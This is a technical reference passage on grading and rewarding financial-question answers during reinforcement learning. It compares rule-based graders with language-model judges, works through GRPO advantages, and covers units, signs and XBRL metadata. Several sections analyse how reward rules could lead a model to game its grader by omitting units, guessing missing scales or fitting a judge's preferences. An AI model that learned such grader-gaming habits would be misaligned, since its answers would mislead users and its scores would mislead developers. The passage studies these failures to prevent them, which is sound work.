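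A judge doesn't need a separate rule for every way of writing a number. In an example from WalkingLabs' *Hands-On*, a tutorial on training a financial model, a company's research spending rises from 4.62% to 5.08% of revenue. A model asked for the change can answer "an increase of 0.46 percentage points" or "from 4.62% to 5.08%". A grader that extracts the last number gets 0.46 from the first answer and 5.08 from the second, but a judge can recognize that both describe the same change.

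The drawback of a language model judge is that it has no fixed tolerance unless its prompt states one. "$5.2 million" is 0.69% below 5,236 thousand dollars, so it passes at a 1% tolerance but fails at 0.2%. If the prompt only tells the judge to check whether two answers match, it may accept this answer on one run and reject it on another.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on difficult cases with two prompts. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the correct verdict in 78.5% of cases with one prompt and less than 64% with the other. DeepSeek-V3 went from 81.8% to 78.6%. A finance judge depends on its prompt in the same way, although these questions weren't about company accounts.

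Inconsistent verdicts also add noise to training. Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group say "$5.2 million" in slightly different words, and the judge accepts five of them. GRPO then makes those five more likely and the other three less likely, although all eight are equally good. WalkingLabs recommends fixing the judge's temperature (the setting that controls randomness), storing its verdicts for reuse and having people check a sample. Storing verdicts makes them consistent for identical inputs, but it repeats any mistake.

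### Snorkel's rules and rLLM's judge

Snorkel AI and rLLM, a training framework from a UC Berkeley team, use different rewards for similar tasks. In both projects, a model answers questions about companies' annual reports by querying tables. Snorkel AI's environment checks answers with rules, using the OpenEnv tolerance described earlier. Snorkel AI says that normalising different number formats removes the need for a model judge and makes training faster and cheaper. rLLM used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge answers when it trained rLLM-FinQA-4B with GRPO on 4,030 questions.

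How each model submits its answer may explain part of the difference. In Snorkel AI's environment, the model calls a `submit_answer` tool with a value such as "6.118", so the grader has little text to interpret. The four tools in rLLM list tables, describe them, run queries and do calculations, but none submits an answer, so the judge probably has to find the result in the model's written reply.

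Snorkel AI's argument also applies only to questions with a single numeric answer. *Finance Reasoning*, a harder Snorkel AI benchmark, includes a question about how significant AT&T's postretirement benefit obligations are in terms of interest, and what this indicates about how the company manages its long-term liabilities. A numeric tolerance cannot be used to grade the second half of that question.

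rLLM reports that its model's score on Snorkel AI's 290 questions rose from 27.9% to 59.7% after training with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and that GPT-5-nano itself scores 50.0%. A judge can grade a model that outperforms it at the task, because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than finding the figures and doing the calculation.

This result doesn't show how the judge handled units. rLLM's documentation names the judge but doesn't give its instructions on scale or rounding. The model could have improved even if the judge had accepted "5,236 million" for 5,236 thousand, because much of the improvement came from better use of the tools. In *Stop Making Models Bigger, Make Them Behave* (Crawford, 2026), a talk about the project, the trained model looks up which tables exist before it writes a query, while a much larger model guesses table names and then invents an answer.

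A new judge prompt should state the rules for units. WalkingLabs gives a sample prompt, which isn't rLLM's own, with questions about the company, the year, the metric, the calculation and whether the answer is direct. The prompt doesn't mention scale, percentages or rounding.

The two projects can't show which reward is better, because neither trained the same model with both. Snorkel AI's post presents rLLM-FinQA-4B as evidence that its environment is useful for training, although a judge supplied that model's rewards. Rules would also save only a modest amount of money at this size. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) puts the cost of a training run at under $500, with GPT-5-nano doing the simpler checks and larger models handling only questions that need several tables.

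### Financial training with rules and with CompassVerifier

Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison using CompassVerifier, a family of models they trained specifically to judge answers. On their own test, the version with 7 billion parameters was right 87.5% of the time overall and 79.4% of the time on mathematics questions, compared with 81.1% and 66.6% for GPT-4.1. They removed answers on which smaller judges agreed, leaving difficult cases, so error rates on ordinary answers should be lower.

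They also removed "numerical answers with ambiguous acceptability thresholds". Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well the judge decides whether $5.2 million is close enough to 5,236 thousand.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (March 2026) compared CompassVerifier-7B with rule-based matching as a source of rewards in *Unlocking Data Value in Finance*. They used GRPO to further train an 8-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on financial questions. For each run, they kept only questions whose reference answer was no longer than a set number of tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes.

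| Reward | Longest reference answer | Training questions | FinQA | TAT-QA | ConvFinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 69.8 | 87.0 | 78.3 |
| Rules | 1 token | 6,000 | 72.1 | 88.9 | 80.2 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 1 token | 6,000 | 75.0 | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 16 tokens | 12,000 | 73.3 | 89.3 | 80.4 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 128 tokens | 25,000 | 73.5 | 89.9 | 80.4 |

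Only the runs with a one-token limit allow a comparison of the rewards alone. In that pair, the run with the judge scored 2.9 points higher than the run with rules on FinQA and 5.2 points lower on ConvFinQA, with almost no difference on TAT-QA. The average over the three tests was 80.4 with rules and 79.7 with the judge.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the judge is more robust than rules, and their average score over nine benchmarks was indeed higher with the judge, at 74.3 compared with 73.3. But most of that advantage comes from tasks without numeric answers. On a test of sentiment in financial news, for example, the score was 82.6 with the judge and 75.1 with rules.

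The one-token limit also makes this a poor test of number matching. Qwen's tokenizer, which the trained model uses, splits numbers into single digits, so 5,236 takes at least four tokens. If Cao and colleagues measured length with that tokenizer, the one-token runs could include labels and single digits but no revenue figures or growth rates. They write that the 16-token limit extended the training data to numerical reasoning.

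The ConvFinQA score recovered to 80.4 with the limits of 16 and 128 tokens. Those runs had more numeric questions, but they also had two and four times as much training data. No rule-based run used the same questions, so the table can't show whether rules would have done as well.

The scoring may also have favoured training with the judge. CompassVerifier-7B graded the answers on all three numeric tests, so a model trained on its judgements could gain points by learning which answers it accepts. This would not explain the fall on ConvFinQA. Each setting has only one reported score, so chance could explain some of the differences in either direction.

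### Two graders on the same 680 cases

The FinReason Cup allows a comparison without any training. Its organisers graded the same baseline program twice, once with a rule-based grader and once with the official judge, GPT-5-mini. As described earlier, a system has to return the value in a company's filing and the value that an audit rule implies. Beskorovainyi converted the published rates to counts:

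| Verdict | Rule-based grader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both values correct | 216 | 225 |
| Reported value wrong (extraction error) | 74 | 27 |
| Only the second value wrong (calculation error) | 390 | 427 |
| Invalid format | 0 | 1 |

The overall scores are close, at 31.76% and 33.09%, but the judge found 47 fewer extraction errors. Both graders check the second value only if they accept the first, so when the judge accepts a reported value that the rules reject, the case becomes either correct or a calculation error. Someone deciding what to fix would therefore put more effort into extraction if they used the rule-based results than if they used the judge's.

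The organisers say the judge recognises the same number written in a different form, which would mean that the rule-based grader wrongly penalised some correct answers. Beskorovainyi suggests that the judge may have accepted some wrong values. The totals fit both explanations, and only the verdicts on individual cases could settle the question.

Beskorovainyi's own system provides a weak hint. The rule-based grader found 15 extraction errors and 8 calculation errors on the 680 development cases, while the judge found 7 extraction errors and 24 calculation errors on the 680 test cases. The system is a program that should write its numbers consistently, so differences in form are a less likely cause here. But the test cases were different and may have been harder to calculate.

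The judge was sometimes stricter than the rule-based grader. It marked 655 of Beskorovainyi's development answers correct, while the rule-based grader marked 657. This contradicts the organisers' statement that a rule-based score is a lower bound on the official one. The task allows no rounding error in the second value, so the graders' results differed even where there was no tolerance to interpret.

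### Partial credit for a wrong unit

A judge can also award partial credit. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) introduced CNFinBench, a financial benchmark with 29 tasks, in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*. They used language models as judges, with a separate scoring guide, or *rubric*, for each type of task. One task is to extract figures such as interest rates from text and calculate with them.

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points out of 5 for an answer with the right digits and the wrong unit. A model that answers "5,236 million" instead of "5,236 thousand" has found the right cell, and it can be useful for a benchmark to distinguish this error from reading the wrong row. But partial credit makes the average score hard to interpret. A model that gets every amount wrong by a factor of 1,000 scores 60%, the same as a model that gets 60 out of 100 answers right and earns nothing for the rest, even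 though only the second is useful to someone who needs the amounts.

The rubric should at least separate a missing unit from a wrong one. A bare "5,236" is incomplete, but a reader who has the table can still interpret it correctly. "5,236 million" means the company took in more than $5 billion, which is a thousand times too much. Partial credit is reasonable for the incomplete answer, but the answer with the wrong unit should get none for accuracy. A benchmark can use a separate score to record whether the model found the right cell.

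In training, the effect of partial credit depends on the other answers in the group. The table shows three GRPO groups of eight answers, where the wrong unit earns 0.6:

| Correct (1) | Wrong unit (0.6) | Other errors (0) | Average reward | Effect on wrong-unit answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | less likely |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.275 | more likely |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.15 | more likely |

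Partial credit therefore encourages the wrong unit on the questions that the model finds hardest. This could be a useful intermediate step if the model later learns the right unit, but the reward doesn't push it towards that unit when no answer in the group is correct. A reward of 0 for a wrong unit is safer, because the model would then learn nothing from such a group.

Cao and colleagues also give wrong answers part of the reward, but they avoid this problem by giving 0.5 to every wrong answer with the correct layout, whatever the mistake. A correct answer with the correct layout gets 1. A wrong unit therefore never scores higher than another error if both answers have the correct layout.

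### Letting the judge interpret and a program compare

A grader can use a language model to read the answer and still apply a fixed tolerance. The model extracts the number, scale and sign, and a program converts the result and compares it with the reference answer. For "revenue was about $5.2 million", the model returns 5.2 and "million". The program converts this to $5,200,000 and compares it with the reference answer of $5,236,000, using a tolerance chosen by the builder, so the model doesn't determine how much rounding to allow. The model can still misread the text.

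Most answers don't need the language model. If the final answer is a number in a known format, the rules can grade it directly, so the grader can send only unclear answers to the model. This is cheaper and keeps the model's errors out of the easy cases.

If the model receives only answers that the rules have rejected, as in *TinyV*, it can correct false penalties but not false rewards. For example, if the rules accept the number in "the loss narrowed by 11.65%", the answer never reaches the model, even if the direction is wrong. For questions about the direction of a change, the grader should therefore also send the model answers that pass the numeric check but describe the direction in words.

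## Which output habits each rule trains

When verdicts from a fixed rule or a model judge are used as rewards, some ways of answering become more common and others die out. The model being trained may learn to calculate better, or it may only learn to write its results differently.

### Eight answers to the growth question

Suppose a model answers the question about the invented company's revenue growth eight times. Five answers give 8.81%, one gives 0.0881 and two are wrong. GRPO assigns each answer an *advantage*, a number that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer, or away from it if the number is negative. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, give the formula they used to train a financial model with 7 billion parameters:

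`advantage = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation`

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards in the group typically lie from their average. If the reference is 0.0881 and the grader accepts only the decimal, the calculation runs as follows:

1. One answer earns 1 and seven earn 0, so the average reward is 1/8, or 0.125.
2. The decimal is 0.875 above the average, and every other answer is 0.125 below it.
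3. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, √((0.875² + 7 × 0.125²) / 8), or about 0.3307.
4. The decimal's advantage is 0.875 / 0.3307, or +2.65. The others get -0.125 / 0.3307, or -0.38.

If the grader accepts both forms, six answers earn 1. The average is then 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer gets 0.25 / 0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong one gets -0.75 / 0.433, or -1.73. The table adds a grader that accepts only percentages:

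| Answer | How many | Only the decimal passes | Both forms pass | Only percentages pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0881 | 1 | +2.65 | +0.58 | -1.29 |
| 8.81% | 5 | -0.38 | +0.58 | +0.77 |
| Wrong | 2 | -0.38 | -1.73 | -1.29 |

With the decimal-only grader, the five right percentages get exactly the same advantage as the two wrong answers.

Accepting only the decimal also weakens training on the calculation, because the advantage applies to every token of an answer. The five percentage answers contain the correct division, 424 by 4,812, so penalizing them makes that division less likely too. Adding up the advantages of all the answers with the right calculation gives a rough measure of the effect. The total is 6 × 0.577, or +3.46, when both forms are accepted, and 2.65 - 5 × 0.378, or +0.76, when only the decimal is accepted. The model still moves towards the right calculation, but less than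 a quarter as strongly. This sum assumes that the answers are about equally long and differ only in the final number.

*Alpha-R1* (2025), a paper on choosing investment signals, mentions later versions of GRPO that correct biases in how it treats long answers and difficult questions. One such version does not divide by the standard deviation. The decimal answer would then get +0.875 and the other seven answers -0.125, so correct answers written as percentages would still score no higher than wrong ones.

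### How the preference spreads

A percentage is penalized most when almost all the other answers are correct decimals. When four of the eight answers are correct decimals, each of them gets +1 and each of the others gets -1. When seven are, each decimal gets only +0.38, but the one remaining answer gets -2.65. Once all eight answers pass, the question has no further effect on training.

Training can also reinforce a correct decimal only if the model sometimes writes one. If it does so in one of every hundred answers, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a correct decimal, and the model learns nothing from the rest. The same can happen with signs. All 19 attempts that Daytona examined lacked the minus sign, so the grader had no correct answer to reward.

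Several financial training pipelines discard groups in which every answer earns the same reward. Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) did this in *FEVO* for a 32-billion-parameter model, after finding that groups with only correct answers could account for up to 70% of a batch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter in *Mint-Agent*, as does Baidu's Qianfan team in the *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2026).

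Such filters save computing time, but they also raise the share of groups with mixed rewards. Under a strict rule, these include questions that the model always answers correctly but in two formats. Selecting difficult questions has the same side effect. Cao and colleagues kept questions on which their model failed at least three of four attempts. Under a decimal-only rule, the growth question would look very hard because only one attempt in eight would pass, although six were correct.

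### The pressure from each rule

The habits below follow from the rules in the earlier sections. "Derived" means that we can work out the habit from the reward calculation but have not measured it in a trained model.

| Rule | Habit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stored form passes | Writing every answer in the dataset's form | Measured elsewhere |
| A unit matters only if the answer names it | Leaving out scale words and percent signs | Derived |
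| Any power of 1,000 passes | Copying the cell without reading "in thousands" | Derived |
| The sign doesn't matter | Subtracting in either order | Derived |
| The tolerance is wide | Rounding early or using the wrong denominator | Habits derived; lost accuracy measured elsewhere |
| Several forms pass equally | Keeping the form that was already common | Measured elsewhere; one related observation in finance |
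| Only a number can pass | Guessing when the scale is missing | Fewer refusals measured elsewhere; guessing the scale derived |

#### The dataset's house style

The clearest measurements of models adapting to a strict format come from arithmetic rather than finance. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, models changed their formatting, and in one case their language, to suit the grader. By the same mechanism, a model trained with a strict rule on FinQA's executed results should learn to answer "what percentage" questions with a decimal.

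Baidu's Qianfan team deliberately built a house style into the reward for one of its training tasks, writing commentary on financial reports. The rules enforce what the team calls industry conventions, such as "pct" instead of "%" for year-on-year changes. They also extract the numbers from the commentary and compare them strictly with values taken from the report.

This is a direct example of rewarding one notation in financial answers, but *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* doesn't measure the resulting habit, because none of its benchmarks count how often the model writes "pct". A parser that recognises only "%" and "percent" would miss the unit in "8.81pct", so a model trained for one grader could lose points with another.

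A model trained to write answers in one format may keep using it when a user asks for another. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence mostly from mathematics, code and general question answering. It cites a test with 58 output constraints not used in training. Models tended to overfit to the few constraints checked in training, although the same kind of training could also make them better at following new ones. It is therefore unclear how far a habit of writing decimals would persist when a user asks for percentages.

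#### Leaving out the unit

A grader that checks the unit only when the answer names one gives the model a reason to say nothing about it. The policy of converting named scales does this if it also accepts a bare number. Suppose the reference is 5,236 thousand and a group contains these answers:

| Answer | How many | Result | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,236 | 4 | pass | +0.38 | +1.51 |
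| 5,236 thousand | 3 | pass | +0.38 | +1.13 |
| 5,236 million | 1 | fail | -2.65 | -2.65 |

The four answers that name a scale total -1.51, even though three of them are right. The four bare numbers total +1.51. Training may teach the model to replace "million" with "thousand", which would be the desired result, but leaving out the word works just as well and doesn't require finding the table's header.

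The narrower percentage rule proposed earlier has the same weakness, because a model that sometimes writes "0.0881%" can avoid the penalty by never writing a percent sign.

#### Ignoring the header or the direction

A rule that accepts any power of 1,000 directly rewards answers at the wrong scale. In a group with five answers of "5,236 thousand", two of "5,236 million" and one that copies 2023 revenue, the first seven pass and get +0.38 each, so training reinforces the answers in millions as strongly as the correct ones. The model learns to find the right row, but the rule doesn't train it to look for "in thousands".

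Ignoring the sign removes a useful correction in the same way. The invented company's net result changed by -134. If seven answers give -134 and one gives 134, a grader that checks signs assigns the wrong answer an advantage of -2.65. A grader that ignores signs gives all eight the same reward, so none of them affects training. The model can then subtract the smaller loss from the larger one without working out whether the company did better or worse.

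Neither rule gives a higher reward for a wrong sign than for a correct one. Sign errors were rare in the FinChain sample, at 0.75% of answers, and they might stay rare in a model that already handles signs well. But if other changes in training make them more common, a reward that ignores sign won't discourage them.

#### Shortcuts within the tolerance

The combined tolerance of 1% relative or 0.01 absolute accepts growth figures of 9% and 8.10% when the right answer is 8.81%. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, four are exact, two are 9% because the model rounded too early, one is 8.10% because the model divided by the wrong year's figure, and one is 88%. The first seven pass, and each gets an advantage of +0.38. With a relative tolerance of 1% alone, the four exact answers get +1 and the other four get -1, so the 9% and 8.10% answers are penalized as much as the 88% answer.

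In an arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues showed that a very loose tolerance can stop a model from learning to be precise. The experiment doesn't show that a model answering financial questions will start to round early, or that a margin of one percentage point is loose enough to make it do so.

A reward can also check how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues multiply three pass-or-fail checks, so an answer that fails any of them earns nothing:

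- The answer must be equivalent to the reference.
- The sources must support every important premise in the calculation.
- The calculation must give the right result when a program replays it, with the correct periods and units.

In principle, this grading rewards a model for reading "in thousands", and it should catch dividing by the wrong year's figure even if the result is close to the reference. A different route to the answer can still pass if the sources support it. The two models trained this way, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, score well on financial benchmarks, but those scores also reflect new training data, fine-tuning and other stages, so they don't isolate the effect of checking units.

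*Fin-PRM* (2025) uses a model to score the individual steps of a financial answer and compares this with rewarding only the final answer. On CFLUE, a Chinese set of financial exam questions, the two rewards gave similar results for the first 60 training steps, and the step-level reward did better later. Because the task was to choose an answer option, the result only indirectly supports checking individual steps in numeric questions.

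#### When the grader has no preference

A grader that accepts both 8.81% and 0.0881 rewards both forms equally, but training may still make the more common form even more common. In the group at the start of this section, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58, but five are percentages and only one is a decimal, so the percentages total +2.89 and the decimal +0.58. In a simple model of training where each form has its own adjustable score, this difference would increase the share of percentages.

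Chance matters most when the two forms are about equally common at the start. A few groups that happen to contain more percentages can make that form more common, and later groups then reinforce the shift. Liu and colleagues include another part of the usual training formula, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which counters this drift by helping to preserve the mixture of forms that model had learned.

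Measurements outside finance fit this account. Tu and colleagues cite an experiment in which outputs collapsed towards one pattern that already dominated after the model's initial training. They also cite a theorem-proving study, which found that GRPO tends to reinforce answers the model is already likely to give and that adding a reward for unlikely correct answers helped counter this.

In a related finance study, *FEVO*, Pang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, only one of which had first learned from long worked solutions that included planning, reflection and backtracking. Both ended up writing answers of similar length. In the example the researchers discuss, the version with this earlier training questioned its own reasoning much more, while the other explained each answer option in turn. This is only a hint that habits can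 survive the same reward, because the researchers don't give a count and the earlier training had also taught that version more about finance. The comparison concerns the style of reasoning and does not cover percentages.

If a builder wants answers in one particular form, accepting several and hoping the model settles on the right one is a poor plan. The examples used in fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate worked answers, may determine the form first. A strict filter on those examples also teaches the model to prefer one form, because it removes correct answers written in others. The filter for *Fin-R1* accepts 98% for 0.98, so its examples can contain both.

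#### Guessing a missing scale

None of the rules in this reference gives a model credit for pointing out that an excerpt doesn't state the scale. The reward therefore favours guessing, since a guess of "thousand" might pass and a refusal earns nothing.

Evidence from general factual questions suggests that models refuse less after this kind of training. In a comparison by Tu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning, left 81. Accuracy on the questions both models attempted also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%.

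Fine-tuning can teach a model to leave fewer questions unanswered, even without reinforcement learning. Among models with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning on reasoning examples alone reduced the number of unanswered questions from 1,136 to 102. A model trained with reinforcement learning left 103 unanswered. A developer who sees a financial model guessing the scale should therefore check the fine-tuning examples as well as the reward.

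### Rewards used for financial models

Most published rewards for financial models depend on both a correct answer and a fixed layout, such as reasoning between one pair of tags and the result between another. *FinWorld* (2025) and *FinLMM-R1* (2025) both do this. *FinLMM-R1* gives the accuracy point only to answers that are exactly equivalent to the reference. If its program treats the same number written in two ways as two different answers, this rule creates the pressure towards a house style described above.

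How the two parts combine determines whether an untidy right answer earns more than a tidy wrong one:

| Reward | Right answer, correct layout | Right answer, faulty layout | Wrong answer, correct layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | at most 1 | 1 |
| Pang and colleagues | 2.0 | -2.0 | -1.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | 1 | 0.25 if one reasoning tag is missing | 0.5 |

In the last two designs, a wrong answer in the correct layout gets a higher reward than a right answer in a faulty layout. This probably matters mainly early in training, since the models have usually learned the layout during fine-tuning. Once every answer in a group has the correct layout, the extra point in *Fin-R1* raises each reward and the average by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

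In GRPO, if every layout is correct, rewards of 2.0 and -1.5 give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Pang and colleagues used another training method, in which a second network predicts the reward, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to their model.

#### How they treat the form of a number

Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max, a large language model, to decide whether an answer earned the accuracy point. Their prompt treats 98% as equal to 0.98 and accepts 1.98 for 2 because it rounds to 2. With such a judge, percentages and decimals should earn the same reward, so training favors neither format. The prompt has no rule for scale words or minus signs. Its rounding rule is also loose when the reference has few digits. For a reference of 2, any answer from 1.5 to just under 2.5 rounds to the right value, so the rule allows errors of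 up to 25%.

The paper gives two examples of correct answers that an exact comparison would reject. In one, the model wrote 13.12% and the reference was 13.1%. In the other, the model wrote $46.18 billion and the reference was 46,184,055,450.1. The answers differ from the references by about 0.15% and 0.01%, so a program that converts "billion" to a number and allows a 0.2% tolerance would accept both.

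A grading program shouldn't ignore powers of ten, because it would then reward some wrong answers. For example, an intermediate version of the model, trained only on worked solutions, correctly calculated a company's price-earnings ratio as 10 but then wrote in its conclusion that the ratio was 100.

Pang and colleagues check answers with rules and add a language model check only when both the answer and the reference are long. Under that description, only the rules check a short numeric answer, so if they don't treat 0.0881 as equal to 8.81%, a correct answer is penalised. The researchers also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones so that the model couldn't earn rewards by guessing a letter, but the grader then has to handle more answers in varying forms.

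They also subtract 0.5 when neither Chinese nor English makes up at least 80% of an answer. This discourages mixing languages, but an answer that switches entirely to either language avoids the penalty.

*DianJin-R1* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires an exact match only for 4,096 Chinese multiple-choice questions, so its reward could not train the model to use a particular numeric format. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the Chinese exam questions rose from 75.48 to 80.32, while its FinQA score fell from 80.28 to 77.72.

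The researchers suspect that the FinQA score fell because all the reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese. The drop is about 29 of 1,147 questions, which could be due to chance. Either way, it is not evidence that a strict numeric rule damaged the model.

A reward can also encourage longer answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the reward for the financial model Fino1 as a combination of accuracy, format and logical consistency. A correct output of more than 8,192 tokens receives an additional length reward. If the grader accepts a wrong answer, that answer could also receive the length reward, which would increase the total reward for the error.

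#### Why the test scores don't reveal the habits

The usual benchmark scores can't show which number format these models learned. The judge that scored *DianJin-R1* on FinQA accepts 0.88 for 88%, and the one for *Fin-R1* also accepts decimals for percentages, so a model could switch entirely from percentages to decimals without changing either score.

The scores show whether training produced more right answers. Reinforcement learning raised *Fin-R1*'s FinQA score from 73.0 to 76.0 and its ConvFinQA score from 81.0 to 85.0. When applied to the starting model without the earlier fine-tuning, it raised the FinQA score from 60.0 to 62.1 and the ConvFinQA score from 66.0 to 76.3.

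Liu and colleagues report that the version without fine-tuning often wrote incoherent answers, which they attribute to a reward based on the final answer and not the reasoning. In their printed example, the words "apple banana" appear in the middle of a price-earnings calculation. That answer also gives a ratio of 4 instead of 10, so it should not have earned the accuracy point. The example shows that the reward failed to make the model coherent, but it can't establish that incoherence helped the model to score.

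### A more precise reward on fewer questions

If unreliable grading leads a model to learn bad habits, one remedy is to train only on questions that the grader can check well. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, preferring a precise reward on a narrower set of tasks to a noisy reward based on similar wording rather than correctness.

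A small classifier, trained to predict whether a compact program could check the answer, selects suitable questions. It picks calculations, multiple-choice questions and other tasks with a short, definite answer. On a validation set, 98% of the questions it selected were labeled checkable, and it found 92% of all the questions with that label. A separate classifier identifies questions that lack necessary information.

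They then applied GRPO with rule-based rewards to two small models that had received no financial fine-tuning, sampling eight answers per question. On a test of 778 financial questions, 114 of them from FinQA, the scores rose as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 64.0 |

Three points correspond to about 23 questions. The result shows that rule-based rewards on selected questions can help, and the equal gains in two models make chance a less likely explanation. It doesn't show whether a precise reward on fewer questions works better than a noisier reward on more questions, because neither model was also trained the second way.

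In another experiment, the team used a model judge to reward answers to difficult questions, and the score rose by only 0.4 points. That experiment started from a different, stronger model that had already been fine-tuned, so the two gains aren't a fair comparison of rules and judges.

Cao and colleagues come closer to a test of the trade-off. In their runs with CompassVerifier, a higher limit on the length of the reference answer let in more questions from more sources, but made the answers harder to judge:

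| Longest reference answer | Training questions | Sources | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6,200 | 19 | 74.3 |
| 16 tokens | 12,200 | 22 | 74.6 |
| 128 tokens | 24,900 | 24 | 73.1 |

The paper concludes that the middle setting offers the best balance and that noisy rewards caused the drop at 128 tokens. Nearly two thirds of that drop comes from one benchmark, Finova, which tests compliance and broader financial tasks. Its score fell from 54.6 to 45.9, while scores on the three numeric tests stayed level or rose slightly. The experiment therefore supports caution with long written answers, but gives no reason to remove numeric questions that have short, well-defined reference answers.

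A short reference answer also doesn't guarantee a precise reward. The growth question has a short answer that a program can check, so a classifier like the one Hayrapetyan and colleagues trained could reasonably select it. The question would still produce the advantages of +2.65 and -0.38 if the grader accepted only the decimal.

Giving the judge more context can make it less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested five prompts on 100 FinQA answers, collecting five verdicts for each answer. Qwen2.5-72B disagreed with human reviewers in 0.4% of cases when it saw only the reference and the model's answer. Adding the question to the prompt raised the error rate to 8.0%, and moving the question and answers to the end raised it to 9.6%.

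A grader often needs the question to determine which unit or direction is correct, so this result is a concern for anyone who relies on a judge to work that out. The test covered only 100 different answers, and the error rate of Qwen2.5-Max, the model that supplied the training rewards, could be higher or lower.

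## Specifying the unit in the question and the reference answer

A grader has to guess the unit when the question doesn't ask for one and the reference answer doesn't record one. A dataset builder can prevent this by specifying the unit in both before testing any model. This takes more work per question, but it removes many of the trade-offs between rewarding wrong answers and penalizing correct ones.

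### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose someone asks of the example table, "How much did the company's result change?" A model could answer -134, 134, -$134,000, 11.65% or -11.65%, and each is right on some reading. The question leaves four details open:

| Detail | What the question leaves open | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | revenue or net result, an amount or a percentage | "the change in net result" |
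| Unit | dollars, thousands or millions | "in thousands of dollars" |
| Direction | -134 or 134 | "2024 minus 2023, with a minus sign if the net result fell" |
| Decimals | how far the model may round | "as a whole number" |

The full question then becomes "What was the change in net result from 2023 to 2024, in thousands of dollars? Calculate 2024 minus 2023 and give a whole number, with a minus sign if the net result fell." The reference answer is -134.

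Question writers can easily forget to specify the quantity because they already have one cell in mind. A filing can hold several figures for the same item and year, such as one for the whole company and one for each segment. In the FinReason Cup's practice cases, Beskorovainyi found 21 questions that appear more than once, 18 of them with different reference answers. Rules about units or rounding can't fix this, because the question has to specify which figure is wanted.

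*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) quotes a typical vague question from MultiHiertt, a benchmark of 10,440 questions about financial reports with several tables each. The question asks for the "growing rate" of a segment's service sales in the year when its product sales were highest. That year was 2018, when service sales fell about 1.75%, from $4,458 million to $4,380 million. The question doesn't specify a unit or a number of decimals, and "growing" suggests an increase. A clearer version would ask for the percentage change in service sales from the previous year, to one decimal place, with a minus sign for a decrease.

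Some questions have flaws that a grader can't fix. Cho and Sun collected answers to 8,872 MultiHiertt questions and dropped 377 (4.2%) because they couldn't reliably determine the right answer, even from the original reports. The reasons included ambiguous and undefined calculations.

### A reference answer with its own unit

A reference answer stored as a bare 5,236 has the same gaps as a vague question. A record with separate fields closes them. Here are records for three questions about the example table, which ask for revenue in thousands of dollars, growth as a percentage to one decimal place, and the change in net result as worded above:

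| Field | 2024 revenue | Revenue growth | Change in net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5,236,000 | 0.08811305 | -134,000 |
| Kind of quantity | money | ratio | money |
| Currency | US dollars | none | US dollars |
| Requested scale | thousands | percent | thousands |
| Sign convention | positive means income | positive means growth | negative means the result fell |
| Requested precision | whole thousands | one decimal | whole thousands |

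The value is always in the basic unit, which is dollars for money and a plain decimal for ratios. The grader uses the requested scale to interpret an answer without a unit. It uses the kind of quantity to decide which conversions make sense, so it never multiplies revenue by 100 to allow for a percentage.

The builder should also store the value unrounded. The fall in service sales is 1.7497%, which rounds to 1.7% at one decimal place. If the builder stores -1.75% and the grader rounds that to one decimal place, the number has been rounded twice and becomes -1.8%. The grader then rejects the correct answer of -1.7% and accepts -1.8%.

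### XBRL's scale and sign attributes

Companies already publish records much like these. Inline XBRL, a version of the XBRL filing format, embeds tags in the report that people read, so software can extract each figure without interpreting the page. For the invented company's 2024 loss, printed as (1,284), a tag would have these attributes:

| Attribute | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `unitRef` | US dollars | gives the currency |
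| `format` | `num-dot-decimal` | treats the comma as a separator between groups of digits |
| `scale` | 3 | multiplies by 10³ |
| `sign` | - | makes the value negative |
| `decimals` | -3 | marks the value as accurate to the nearest thousand |

XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 1*, the official specification, sets the order of the conversion steps. Software first applies the format, which turns "1,284" into 1284. It then multiplies by the scale to get 1,284,000, and finally changes the sign to get -1,284,000.

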